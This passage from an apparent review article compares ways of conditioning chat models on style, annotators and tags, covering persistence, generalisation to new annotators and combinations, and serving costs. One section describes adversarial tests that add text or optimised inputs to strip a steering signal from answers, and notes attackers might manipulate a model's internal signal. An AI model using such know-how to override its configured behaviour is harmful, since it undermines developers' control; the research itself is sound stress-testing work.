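| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Final answer only | 76.3 | 50.5 | 54.9 |

In each pair, the higher score is for the style that chat models probably use by default. The 99.2 for formal answers is therefore weak evidence that the models followed the instruction, since they might have written formally without it. A fourth column with results for no instruction would show how much of each score is due to the default.

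The low informal score suggests that many answers stayed formal despite the request. Relevant, neutral answers would earn 67% if the researchers simply reversed the formality scale, and seven of the nine models scored below that. Scores ranged from 16.3 for Llama 3.1 8B to 76.3 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Size doesn't explain the range, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 28.6 while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 52.9.

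The measure may be part of the problem. The judge's instructions combine formality with politeness and mention Japanese and Korean honorifics, so a relaxed answer with polite verb endings might not count as casual. Larger judge models agreed with the original one on about 92% of items across the whole study, but they came from the same Qwen3 family. All nine models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be more flexible.

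A trained tag would not necessarily solve the problem. Adaptive steering also learned from examples, and it scored 15.4 for informality, far below the plain instruction. If the demonstrations include very few casual answers, a model has little to learn from, whether they are marked with a tag or a sentence. A developer who wants a casual setting may need to collect casual demonstrations before choosing between the two.

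### Instructions and attribute lists on the same base model

Castillo and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they trained the same model on the same answers with both kinds of signal. They began with the Pythia model that had received basic chat training. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each of 137,001 questions three times, each time with a different theme from a pool of 14,917 themes. Each answer had to express its theme from the first sentence without naming it, and the theme wasn't allowed to change a correct answer. A check for such changes removed about 12% of the answers and left 361,018.

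The researchers trained one version of the model with a plain-language instruction about the theme before each question, and the other with a SteerLM-style list of up to four attributes, each with a level from 0 to 10. They also trained both versions on unthemed answers, with no instruction or list, so that the models would still respond normally when nobody requested a theme.

The researchers compared both with their own model, Mancelle-3B, which receives tags through a separate channel that the text can't alter. An encoder reads the tags and passes the result to the part of the model that generates text. Mancelle-3B also learned from the themed answers.

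All the models then answered ten questions for each of 100 concepts held out from training, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers from 0 to 2.

| Model | Signal | Concept | Follows the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, basic chat training | Plain instruction | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, trained on themed answers | Plain instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, trained on themed answers | Attribute list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
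| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel, set from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel, set from one sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Plain instruction | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Training on varied instructions raised Pythia's concept score from 0.45 to 1.61, the highest in the comparison, but lowered its fluency score from 1.22 to 1.08. The concept gain is good evidence that a model can learn to follow descriptions it has never seen, and that weak results from prompting an older model may be due more to its training than to the use of plain language.

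The trained instructions also beat the trained attribute lists by 0.48 points, but the test favored the instructions because they had the same form in training and testing. The attribute lists described real answers during training. At test time no answer existed yet, so the researchers chose the four attributes whose descriptions best matched the concept. The same matching method produced settings for Mancelle-3B that barely resembled those derived from examples. The model may have followed its attribute list well and still missed the concept because the list was wrong.

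The lower score isn't just an artefact, though, because choosing the right attributes is a real difficulty with tags. It should be less of a problem with nine familiar attributes than with the 844 in this study, since a developer who wants shorter answers can easily find "verbosity" on a short list. The result also may not hold for tone or length, because the test concepts were mostly subjects, such as terms related to electrical circuits, rather than styles of writing.

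Mancelle-3B's advantage is harder to assess because it differs from Pythia in architecture and pretraining. The researchers therefore trained a 412-million-parameter version and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same documents and chat data. The separate channel scored 1.51 for concepts, compared with 0.76 for a plain instruction to the ordinary model and 0.93 for a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. But the ordinary model's training data included the themed answers without stating their themes. The small-scale experiment also did not include a model trained on plain instructions, the strongest alternative at the larger size.

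### When the conversation contradicts the signal

A high score for style on a single question doesn't show that a model will keep that style through a conversation. A user may write casually to a formal assistant, paste in a chatty email or ask it to relax, any of which could make the model less formal.

The mixture formula explains how this can happen. A plain instruction makes formal answers more likely, but the rest of the conversation also affects the model's estimate. Suppose the instruction raises the odds of a formal answer to 100 to 1, and each casual sentence is three times as likely in a conversation with casual answers. After n such sentences, the odds are

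100 / 3ⁿ

The odds of a formal answer are about 1.2 to 1 after four sentences and 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance, after six. These numbers are invented, and a model trained to obey its system message should resist more strongly, but they illustrate the weakness that Castillo and colleagues set out to remove.

Their solution is to supply the manner f as a separate input. The weights p(f | s) then drop out of the mixture formula, which leaves

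p(next token | s, f)

where s is the text so far. The model no longer has to estimate f, so casual sentences can't change the estimate. They can still influence the answer in other ways, because the next token depends on s as well as f.

The same algebra applies to a tag written in the prompt. If the tag "formal" always came before formal answers in training, an ideal model would treat it as conclusive, however casual the conversation. Real models may not learn this, because in ordinary data the text seldom contradicts the tag and either one can predict the answer. Castillo and colleagues dealt with this during pretraining by joining unrelated passages at 15% of the boundaries between segments, so the preceding text was often a poor guide and the model had to rely on the signal. A developer could do something similar with ordinary tags by including casual conversations in which answers tagged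 "formal" are still formal.

The researchers measured persistence by adding text to each question, meant to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent. In the mildest test, a language model proposed up to eight additions per concept. In a stronger test, another model learned to write the additions through trial and error. In the strongest, the researchers used access to the model's internals to optimise an added input that didn't have to be readable text. The table gives concept scores for 50 concepts.

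| Model and signal | Before | After proposed text | After learned text | After optimised input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel set from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, trained instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, trained attribute lists | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plain instruction | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

(The "before" scores come from the mildest test. Those measured before the other two tests differ from them by at most 0.05.)

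Training made plain instructions much more persistent. In the mildest test, Pythia kept 85% of its concept score and Qwen kept only 26%. Pythia's score after that test was higher than Mancelle-3B's, although Mancelle-3B had lost less. The order reversed in the stronger tests. Trained instructions kept 69% of their score after the learned text but only about a third after the optimised input, compared with 81% for the separate channel. Trained attribute lists had lower final scores than trained instructions in every test, so the advantage came from the separate channel rather than from using tags.

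The separate channel has limits too. Mancelle-3B predicts some of its own signals from the text it has already written, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might influence those predictions. Someone who can alter the model's internal activations can also weaken its steering about as much as they could with other steering methods.

Low persistence isn't always a fault. The steering instruction and the added text were both in the user's message, and the added text started from a polite request to avoid the concept. A chat model that follows the later request may be doing what its developers intended, just as Qwen3 learned to obey the latest of several reasoning tags. A fairer test of prompting would put the instruction in the system message and use a model trained to give that message priority. Whether the signal should override later requests also depends on who set it. A hospital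 may want its assistant to stay formal when a patient writes casually, but few would want it to ignore a patient who asks for simpler words.

These tests provide little evidence about gradual drift, because each used a single question and an answer of at most 128 new tokens. A better test would keep one setting fixed for 20 or more turns with a casual user and measure the formality of each reply. It would compare a system message, a trained tag and a separate channel, and include a control conversation in which the user writes formally.

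### Choosing a signal

For most tones, it makes sense to start with a plain instruction, because it needs no new data and a developer can judge it within an hour. Comparing the answers with ones written without the instruction would show whether a good score comes from the instruction or only from the model's default tone. If the model follows the instruction only some of the time, training on varied instructions is a better next step than training on a fixed list of tags, at least on the evidence from Pythia.

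The case for numerical tags is stronger when users need to control the degree of a property. "Write a bit less" doesn't specify how much less, whereas a numerical setting can correspond to a measured amount. MCTune's trained model came closer to requested word counts and other features than GPT-3.5 Turbo did when prompted with the same tags. Mancelle-3B's strength setting also produced intermediate results. Its average concept score rose from 0.37 at strength 3 to 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6, while the combined score for fluency and following the question fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. However, these scores are averages over 100 concepts, so the concept score could rise because more concepts appear rather than because each one gradually becomes stronger.

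A tag also suits a switch that software has to set and check, such as the one between Qwen3's reasoning modes.

The separate channel has the best evidence for persistence, but it is the least practical option for someone who already has a good chat model. Castillo and colleagues added the channel during pretraining, and their model scored 35% on MMLU, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Most developers would do better to train an existing model on conversations that contradict its instructions.

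Developers who have already tagged their demonstrations can train a model on both tags and instructions. The themed answers used for Pythia show that the same data can support either. Developers can turn "verbosity:1" into many differently worded requests for a short answer and train on those alongside the number. A user could then write a sentence for an unusual request and set a number when the exact amount matters.

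## Whether conditioning carries over to new annotators and new combinations

A plain instruction can describe a style that doesn't appear in any of the demonstrations. An annotator ID or an arbitrary tag means only what the model learned in training. That meaning may not carry over to an annotator who wrote none of the training data, or to a combination of tags that never occurred there, such as "casual" with "long" when all the long answers were formal.

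New annotators are less of a problem for demonstrations than for labels, because a developer has to train on a new annotator's answers to benefit from them and can assign an ID at the same time. It is harder to make a model answer like a person or community that has written no demonstrations, when the developer knows only a few facts about them, such as age or profession.

### How much a group reveals about its members

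Let G be a group that each annotator belongs to, such as a profession. Anyone who knows the annotator also knows the group, so the gain from an annotator ID splits into two parts:

I(Y; A | X) = I(Y; G | X) + I(Y; A | X, G)

The term I(Y; G | X) is the information that the group alone provides about the answer. The rest comes from differences between people in the same group, which a model can't infer for a person it has no data on.

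A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting how one member will answer. Suppose a team has equal numbers of pharmacists and doctors, and that 60% of the pharmacists are cautious but only 40% of the doctors are. Cautious members refuse the borderline medical question 90% of the time, and the others refuse it 10% of the time. Pharmacists then refuse 58% of the time and doctors 42%, a gap that would show up in a survey of the team. But knowing the profession removes only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is a refusal, while knowing the individual removes 0.53.

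### Demographics and IDs on the same tasks

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information a language model can learn. They combined five datasets in which people rated the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations. The combined dataset has 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators, all with a recorded age, gender, race and education.

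The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave a particular text. They trained four versions, which differed only in what the input contained about the annotator. For an invented annotator, the inputs would look like this:

| Version | Input |
|---|---|
| Text only | Thanks for nothing. |
| Demographics | Annotator: asian, 30 to 34 years old, a man, a graduate degree. Text: Thanks for nothing. |
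| ID | Annotator: unique identifier 7. Text: Thanks for nothing. |
| Both | Annotator: unique identifier 7, asian, 30 to 34 years old, a man, a graduate degree. Text: Thanks for nothing. |

The researchers split the data in two ways. One split tested the model on new texts from annotators it had trained on, and the other tested it on new annotators. For sentiment, the second split meant training on 1,036 people and predicting the ratings of 297 others. The researchers ran each experiment with 30 random seeds and averaged the macro F1 scores, which allowed them to detect small differences.

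| Added to the text | New texts, known annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain on every task | Negligible gain |
| ID | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Negligible gain |

The IDs produced a large gain even though they were ordinary text, which had mostly worked badly for Deng and colleagues and for the shared adapter that wrote explanations. One difference is that Orlikowski and colleagues also trained the token embeddings, so the model could learn new meanings for the digits. The shared adapter may not have been able to do this, but it also had a much harder task, since it wrote explanations rather than predicting ratings.

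An ID shouldn't help with new annotators, because the model has never seen it. Demographics could have helped, because the model had trained on ratings from other people of the same age, gender, race and education. It may also have trained on other people's ratings of the same comment, so it had a good chance to learn how the remaining differences in ratings depend on demographics.

### Why demographics seemed to help

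Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics helped with known annotators but not new ones because the model was using rare profiles as IDs. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a non-binary White person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. A model that learns how people with the second profile rate comments has learned only how that one person rates them.

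If a demographic profile works as an ID, adding it should help most for annotators whose profile nobody else shares. In a comparison of these annotators with those who had the most common profiles, adding demographics produced the largest gains for people with unique profiles and no consistent or substantial gain for people with common ones.

Another reading the researchers consider is that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. This is hard to test directly, because the only person with a given profile can't be in both the training and test data. But if rare profiles carried such information in addition to identity, demographics might have improved on the annotator ID, and they didn't.

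The experiment covered only annotators in the United States and four broad attributes. A shorter test with Mistral 7B found the same pattern for new texts on two of the tasks, but did not cover new annotators. More specific information about annotators might carry over better. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a small study of sexism labels in which annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. For the medical question, a new annotator's answer to "How much risk should a patient be free to take?" might be more useful than their age.

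### Conflicting evidence

Other studies have found demographics more useful. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than IDs did, and that IDs did worse than the text alone. The cause could be too few ratings per person or a model that uses IDs badly. Orlikowski and colleagues do not identify the cause and suggest that future work examine the datasets and model designs.

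Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, compared a small hate speech classifier that received only the text with one that also received annotator demographics. They used a dataset with 11,143 annotators and made 1,400 random splits for each of two versions of the task, one with the label "unclear" and one without it. In every split, the test comments and annotators were both new.

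Whether demographics helped depended on the train/test split. With three labels, the gain tended to be larger when annotators disagreed less in the training data (correlation −0.32) and more in the test data (0.26). This makes sense because consistent training labels make group patterns easier to learn, and demographics can only help where the text doesn't settle the label. Gains also tended to be larger with more training data and more demographic profiles shared between training and test. With two labels, the gain correlated much more strongly with disagreement in the training data (−0.89) and hardly at all with disagreement in the test data.

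The gains were small. The researchers measured them with AUC, which for two labels is the percentage chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. In one favourable case, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while adding demographics shuffled between annotators lowered it to 64.5. The classifier had therefore learned a real connection between people's demographics and their labels. In an unfavourable split, the same kind of classifier gained nothing from demographics.

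Cai and Zafarani also built a model that uses demographics selectively. It starts from the scores z that a text-only model gives the labels and adds a demographic correction r:

z + α · r

The weight α is close to 0 when the text-only model is confident and rises as it becomes less certain. With BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, this weighting raised AUC by 0.32 points for new annotators, compared with 0.15 for demographics added in the ordinary way. These results moderate the conclusion of Orlikowski and colleagues without overturning it, since the benefit of demographics can carry over to new people but seems small.

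### Prompting with a demographic profile

A developer with no data from a group might ask a chat model to answer as a member of it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data that Orlikowski and colleagues had collected. It compared the probability a model gave each of the five ratings with the share of each group that had chosen that rating, rather than predicting individual ratings.

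One example was a Reddit comment that used a swear word and criticised men who restrict women's control over their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the researchers prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with each gender.

| | Not at all | Barely | Somewhat | Moderately | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model, prompted as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
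| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model, prompted as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The score for each group is 1 − d/4, where d is the amount of probability that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it would have to move. The model scored 0.91 for men and 0.67 for women. Without a profile, it scored 0.76 for men and 0.64 for women, so the profile helped much more with the men. The women disagreed with each other, and the model replaced their disagreement with a single likely answer. Four people per group is too few to conclude anything about men and women in general, but the example shows how a persona can hide disagreement within a group.

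Across the study, models without a profile were closest to the ratings of White, college-educated annotators. Adding a profile made little difference on average for instruction-tuned models, because it moved predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. These effects were strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes in one profile moved predictions even further from minority groups' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues compared matched models before and after instruction tuning and found the asymmetry only afterwards, so they identify instruction tuning as a possible source.

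These models were not trained on the annotators' ratings, and such training can help a lot. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that a Llama model without fine-tuning predicted annotators' ratings worst of all the models tested, and that LoRA fine-tuning brought it much closer to the others. Still, a demographic persona is a poor way to represent people missing from an annotation team, because it may work worst for the groups most likely to be missing.

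### Ways to handle someone new

A new annotator can instead be asked for a few examples. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which a person's own past annotations or values predicted their judgments better than demographics did. For written answers, the VariErr and paraphrase experiments with 50 examples in the prompt effectively tested this on new annotators, because the prompted models had never been trained on those people's data. The results suggest that examples may be enough for someone with a distinctive writing style but not for someone who writes much like everyone else.

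The choice of examples matters too. Suppose a developer thinks a newcomer is equally likely to resemble the cautious annotator or the forthcoming one. Each refusal of a borderline medical question is nine times as likely to come from a cautious person, so two refusals raise the odds that the newcomer is cautious to 81 to 1. But sensitive prompts were so rare in InstructGPT's training data that an annotator with an equal share of the work would have seen about three, and perhaps no borderline medical questions. A developer who cares about caution should therefore give every newcomer the same short set of borderline questions.

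More questions are needed when people differ less. If cautious people refuse 60% of the time and forthcoming people 40%, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and some answers favor the wrong group. It would then take about 36 answers, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1.

Once the developer knows which existing annotators a newcomer resembles, the model can use those annotators' group head or adapter. A group based on behaviour can be far more informative than one based on background. In the pharmacist and doctor example, sorting people by how often they refuse would capture all 0.53 bits, compared with 0.02 for sorting them by profession. Grouping still loses whatever is particular to the newcomer, who may be cautious about drugs but relaxed about legal questions.

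A developer can also avoid the problem of new annotators by tagging answers instead of people, because a newcomer's short, formal answer gets the same tags as anyone else's. The model still needs to handle combinations of tags it didn't see in training.

### A tag combination left out of training

NVIDIA's nine attributes, each with five levels, allow about 1.95 million (5⁹) combinations. That is more than 50 times the number of scored answers in HelpSteer, so a user can easily request a combination that no training example had.

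To test whether a model can handle this, researchers leave some combinations out of training. The smallest version has two tags:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | In training | In training |
| Casual | In training | Only in the test |

Suppose a model sees the tags "casual" and "long" in training, but never together. The training data can't determine how the model should respond when they appear together. If formal answers average 40 words when short and 200 when long, and short casual answers average 30, the model could learn that "long" adds 160 words, which predicts 190 words for a long casual answer. It could also learn that "long" multiplies the length by five, which predicts 150. Both rules fit these averages, as does a rule that treats each combination as a separate style and predicts nothing about the missing one.

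Conditioning would carry over less well if the training data covered fewer combinations. If the nurse wrote every warm demonstration and all her answers were medical, "warm" could mean a tone or a subject, and no training example would show which. To separate the two, the training data would need a few warm legal answers or a few plain medical ones.

### Commands and codes in 2022

Zhang, Glass and He (2022) compared codes with plain-language commands in an early paper, *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to write news articles with a given topic and length, and Yelp reviews with a given sentiment and length. One version received a learned code for each property, and the other received a command such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic."

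The researchers produced the commands with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules that replace placeholders with randomly chosen words and phrases. The rules might turn "business" into "commerce", for example, so the training data contained many wordings of each request. The model handled new wordings better after training on these commands than after training on 40 fixed templates.

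To test new combinations, the researchers removed the length from every command for one topic, such as sports, and then asked for sports articles of a particular length. The table gives the share of outputs with both requested properties. In the last two rows, a separate classifier steers the language model by judging whether the text so far fits the command.

| Signal | Combinations | News | Reviews |
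|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | All in training | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Commands | All in training | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| Commands | New | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| Commands, with classifier | All in training | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| Commands, with classifier | New | 54.8% | 4.6% |

The model that read commands directly lost only one or two points on new combinations. The classifier version did much better on news when it had seen every combination, but lost 37 points on new ones. On reviews, it fell to about the 4% expected from guessing among 25 combinations.

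This test was easier than the grid, though, because the training data still contained sports articles of every length. Their commands just didn't mention length. The model had to combine two familiar requests, but it never had to write a kind of text it hadn't seen. Zhang and colleagues also tested new combinations only with commands, so their results don't show whether codes would have done worse.

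Commands have a clearer advantage with new values of a property. A command can name a fifth topic even if the model was trained on only four, but a model with codes for four topics has no code for a fifth. When the researchers removed one topic from training, the command model wrote about it 22.2% of the time when asked, compared with 96.7% for topics included in training. Adding other news datasets with different topics raised the 22.2% to 44.8%. Varied training thus helped the model follow a new request, as it did for the safety configurations and for Castillo and colleagues' themed answers.

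### Emotions and dialogue acts in 2023

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Seen to Unseen*. Each reply in their conversation data had one tag for its emotion and another for its act, such as asking a question or giving information. They trained DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, on replies with 18 combinations of emotion and act, and tested it on six others. Unlike in the news test, the held-out combinations never appeared in the training set.

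One version used control codes in the manner of CTRL. The researchers' own version, DCG, passes the tags through a small shared network that turns them into input vectors, and adds a loss that teaches the model to distinguish combinations. For a reply r, a conversation d and the correct combination c, this loss is

−ln [P(r | d, c) / (P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′))]

where each c′ is an incorrect combination that differs from c in at least one tag. With one incorrect combination, the loss is 0.69 if the reply is equally likely under both and 0.41 if it is twice as likely under the correct one. The model can't lower this loss by ignoring the tags.

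| Model | Emotion, seen combinations | Emotion, new | Act, seen combinations | Act, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 71.3% | 67.3% | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| DCG | 71.1% | 70.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% |

With control codes, accuracy on new combinations fell by 4 points for emotion and almost 10 for act. Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT produced the right act 27.8% of the time on the same new combinations. Fine-tuning with control codes raised this by less than 6 points, and plain fine-tuning raised it slightly more, to 35.7%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that control codes may make a model overfit the combinations it has seen.

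DCG's scores barely dropped from seen to new combinations, which suggests that the drop with codes isn't mainly due to difficulty, although the two sets use different test replies and the new one may be harder. DCG was about 4 points worse than codes at producing acts in seen combinations, so its advantage is specific to new ones. When DCG was trained without its extra loss term, its emotion accuracy on new combinations fell by 10 points, but its act accuracy barely changed.

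GPT-2 small and DialoGPT are far smaller than current chat models, which were pretrained on a lot of long, casual text. A current model may need only to recognise the words "casual" and "long", especially if the tags are ordinary words rather than new tokens. Pretraining would not help in this way with a combination of arbitrary codes.

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing which combinations to collect. If each setting had the same effect regardless of the others, a model could learn all nine NVIDIA attributes from 37 well-chosen combinations, consisting of one starting combination and four more for each attribute that change only its level. But settings interact, as verbosity and helpfulness do in HelpSteer, so a developer should also collect demonstrations for pairs that users are likely to request together. A developer who already has long casual answers can test the model by training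 a trial version without them, requesting long casual answers from it, and comparing the results with those of a model trained on all the data.

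## What conditioning costs in data, training and deployment

Besides collecting demonstrations for missing combinations, a developer who conditions a model instead of training a pooled one has to label the data, may have to store extra weights, and has to test and maintain the settings for as long as people use them.

The table compares five methods. Its parameter counts are for a model the size of Llama 7B, an early Meta model with 32 layers, internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

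| Method | Data needed | Added parameters | Serving | Work when annotators change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID token | A record of who wrote each demonstration | 4,096 per annotator | One more token in the prompt | Train the shared model further to add someone, retrain it to remove their influence |
| Separate head | The same record | About 131 million per annotator | Software that sends each request to the right head | Train or delete a head, though the shared layers keep what they learned |
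| Adapter | The same record, with enough text from each person | About 8.4 million per annotator | Extra memory, and software that handles many adapters at once | Train or delete one adapter |
| Tags | Scores for every answer | None, or a few new tokens | From one token to a few dozen | Score the newcomer's answers on the same scale |
| Plain instructions | None at first, varied descriptions if the developer trains on them | None | A sentence or more in the prompt | None, unless the wanted style changes |

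In the experiments with labels, each head had about 1,500 weights. A head that generates text needs about 131 million, one for every pairing of the model's 4,096 hidden dimensions with its 32,000 vocabulary tokens. At two bytes per weight, 40 such heads take up 10.5 GB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model.

### Labels and thin data

Recording annotator IDs from the start takes almost no effort, because annotators are usually logged in to the annotation software. Recovering the IDs later may be impossible.

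Attribute scores take more work to collect. If a person needs three minutes to score a demonstration, scoring 10,000 of them takes 500 hours, or 1,500 hours if three people score each one. Training a model to predict the scores reduces this work, because people then need to score only a smaller set, such as the one NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer.

A language model can also write the labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe the topic of each pretraining document in two or three words. This took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model, so they considered it impractical. Demonstration sets are far smaller than their 160 billion training tokens, since 10,000 demonstrations of 200 tokens come to 2 million. At the same rate per token, labelling them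 would take about a minute of GPU time, so most of the time would go into having people check the labels.

However the labels are made, they divide the data into small groups. If 40 annotators write equal shares of 10,000 demonstrations, each writes 250. Labeling the same data by three attributes with five levels each gives 125 combinations, with an average of 80 demonstrations per combination. Labeling by both annotator and attributes would give 5,000 combinations, with an average of two demonstrations each.

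Demonstrations from every cell train the same weights, so the model doesn't have to learn each cell separately. If the levels are equally common, each level appears in 2,000 demonstrations. The model can learn what "long" means from all 2,000 and use it in a cell that has only a few. If the attributes don't interact, 13 well-chosen combinations would be enough, by the same reasoning that gave 37 for NVIDIA's nine attributes. Sharing weights also helps with ID tokens, because the model can learn facts and grammar from everyone's demonstrations and needs an annotator's own 250 only to learn that person's habits. A separate adapter starts from the same pretrained model but learns everything else from those 250.

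Uneven coverage makes the problem worse. If 10% of answers have the top level of each attribute, and the attributes are independent, about 10 of the 10,000 demonstrations will have all three. If 5% do, the expected number is about one. When attributes rarely occur together, some combinations have even fewer examples.

Annotators can differ even more in how many examples they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that individual annotators labelled between 3 and 4,800 GoEmotions comments. A developer can't train a useful adapter on three examples. Grouping similar annotators would help here too and would reduce the number of training runs.

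Training 40 adapters on 250 demonstrations each needn't take much more compute than training one adapter on all 10,000, because the total number of tokens is the same. The extra work is in starting, tuning and checking 40 runs, and a method such as CAPO adds a second round of training to each.

### Storing and serving adapters

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA's two thin matrices at rank 8 (an inner width of 8) contain

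2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers typically adapt four attention matrices in each layer. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 128 matrices, and the adapter for them contains about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 MB at two bytes each. Adapters for 1,000 annotators need about 17 GB. At rank 32, which the study of VariErr explanations used, they would need four times as much.

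A server's main memory can hold that easily, but GPU memory is scarcer. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), existing systems keep adapters there beside the model's weights and its key-value (KV) cache. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. In Llama 7B it takes up about half a megabyte per token, so one rank-8 adapter uses as much memory as 32 tokens of conversation. Many newer models have smaller KV caches, which makes an adapter larger by comparison.

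Speed is harder to preserve, because GPUs are efficient only when they process many requests together. A developer can merge an adapter into the main weights, which adds no delay, but requests for different annotators then need different models. Sheng and colleagues kept the weights separate and used the fact that

(W + s · B · A) x = W x + s · B (A x)

where x is the model's internal representation of a request. The first term is the same calculation for every request, so the GPU can do it for all of them at once. The system then adds the much smaller second term using each request's own adapter. It keeps all adapters in main memory and copies only those it needs to the GPU.

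With Llama 7B on one GPU, Sheng and colleagues served 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When they instead merged each adapter into its own copy of the model, they served 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

More recent measurements show a larger slowdown. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a widely used serving program, with 256 simultaneous requests. Spreading the requests over 128 adapters instead of 8 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for Mistral 7B.

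The two results are compatible. In the earlier test, most of the 2,000 adapters were idle at any moment, and a few popular ones received many of the requests. In the later test, all 128 were active, with an average of two requests each. The slowdown depends mainly on how many different adapters are in use at once, so a service that offers 1,000 annotators may run almost as fast as one that offers 10 if most users choose the same few.

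Part of the slowdown is avoidable. The tested version of vLLM reserved enough blocks of GPU work for each adapter to handle all 256 requests, so an adapter with 10 requests got 16 blocks when it needed only one. Matching the number of blocks to the largest group of requests cut the time spent on adapter calculations by about 28%.

Li and colleagues also switched adapters off partway through an answer and let the main model finish. With both changes, the system handled 2.6 times as many requests with Llama and 3.0 times as many with Mistral, while accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. Switching off early might suit style adapters, since the opening of an answer influences the style of the rest. But the tests measured accuracy in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and if the main model never learned an annotator's habits, the answer could soon stop reflecting them once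 the adapter is off.

Compressing the adapters is another option. In *LoRAForge*, Li and Voigt (2026) discarded all but the most important directions in each of 85 trained adapters. About 7.7% of the parameters remained, and average task scores fell by at most 1.2 points out of 100. At that ratio, a 17 MB adapter would shrink to 1.3 MB. These tests didn't cover style either, and an annotator's subtler habits might be among the first things lost.

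Developers using these systems should probably choose LoRA over less common kinds of adapter. *Scute* (2026) reports that serving programs reject other kinds, and that converting one of them to LoRA reduced accuracy by up to 23.2 points. The paper's own software can serve several kinds together, but it takes 5–17% more time per token than LoRA alone.

### Tags and prompt caching

Tags avoid all of this because every request uses the same weights. They can still raise costs by interfering with prompt caching. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system message, a provider can save the KV cache for that text and reuse it. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of reused input at roughly a tenth of the standard rate. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four commercial models on long tasks and found that caching cut costs by 41–80% and the wait for the first token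 by 6–31%.

Cached computation can be reused only for the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier one from the first token onward. A tag at the start of the prompt therefore prevents requests with different settings from sharing the computation for the text that follows. Placing the tag at the end avoids this. OpenAI advises developers to put stable instructions first and user-specific content last.

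Suppose 100 requests arrive within half an hour and share a 2,000-token system message. For most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save text and 0.1 times to reuse it. The table gives the total cost of the system message as a multiple of the normal price for processing it once.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tag after the system message | 1 × 1.25 + 99 × 0.1 | 11.15 |
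| Tag before it, 10 settings in use | 10 × 1.25 + 90 × 0.1 | 21.5 |
| Tag before it, a different setting each time | 100 × 1.25 | 125 |
| No caching | 100 × 1 | 100 |

With 125 possible combinations of tags, the third arrangement is a real risk. The developer has to choose where to put the tags before training, because a model trained with tags in one place may not respond to them in another. NVIDIA's SteerLM format avoids the problem by putting the scores after the question. Built-in settings can also cause it. OpenAI warns that changing the reasoning effort can rewrite hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, and lets developers using supported models add the change later in the conversation instead.

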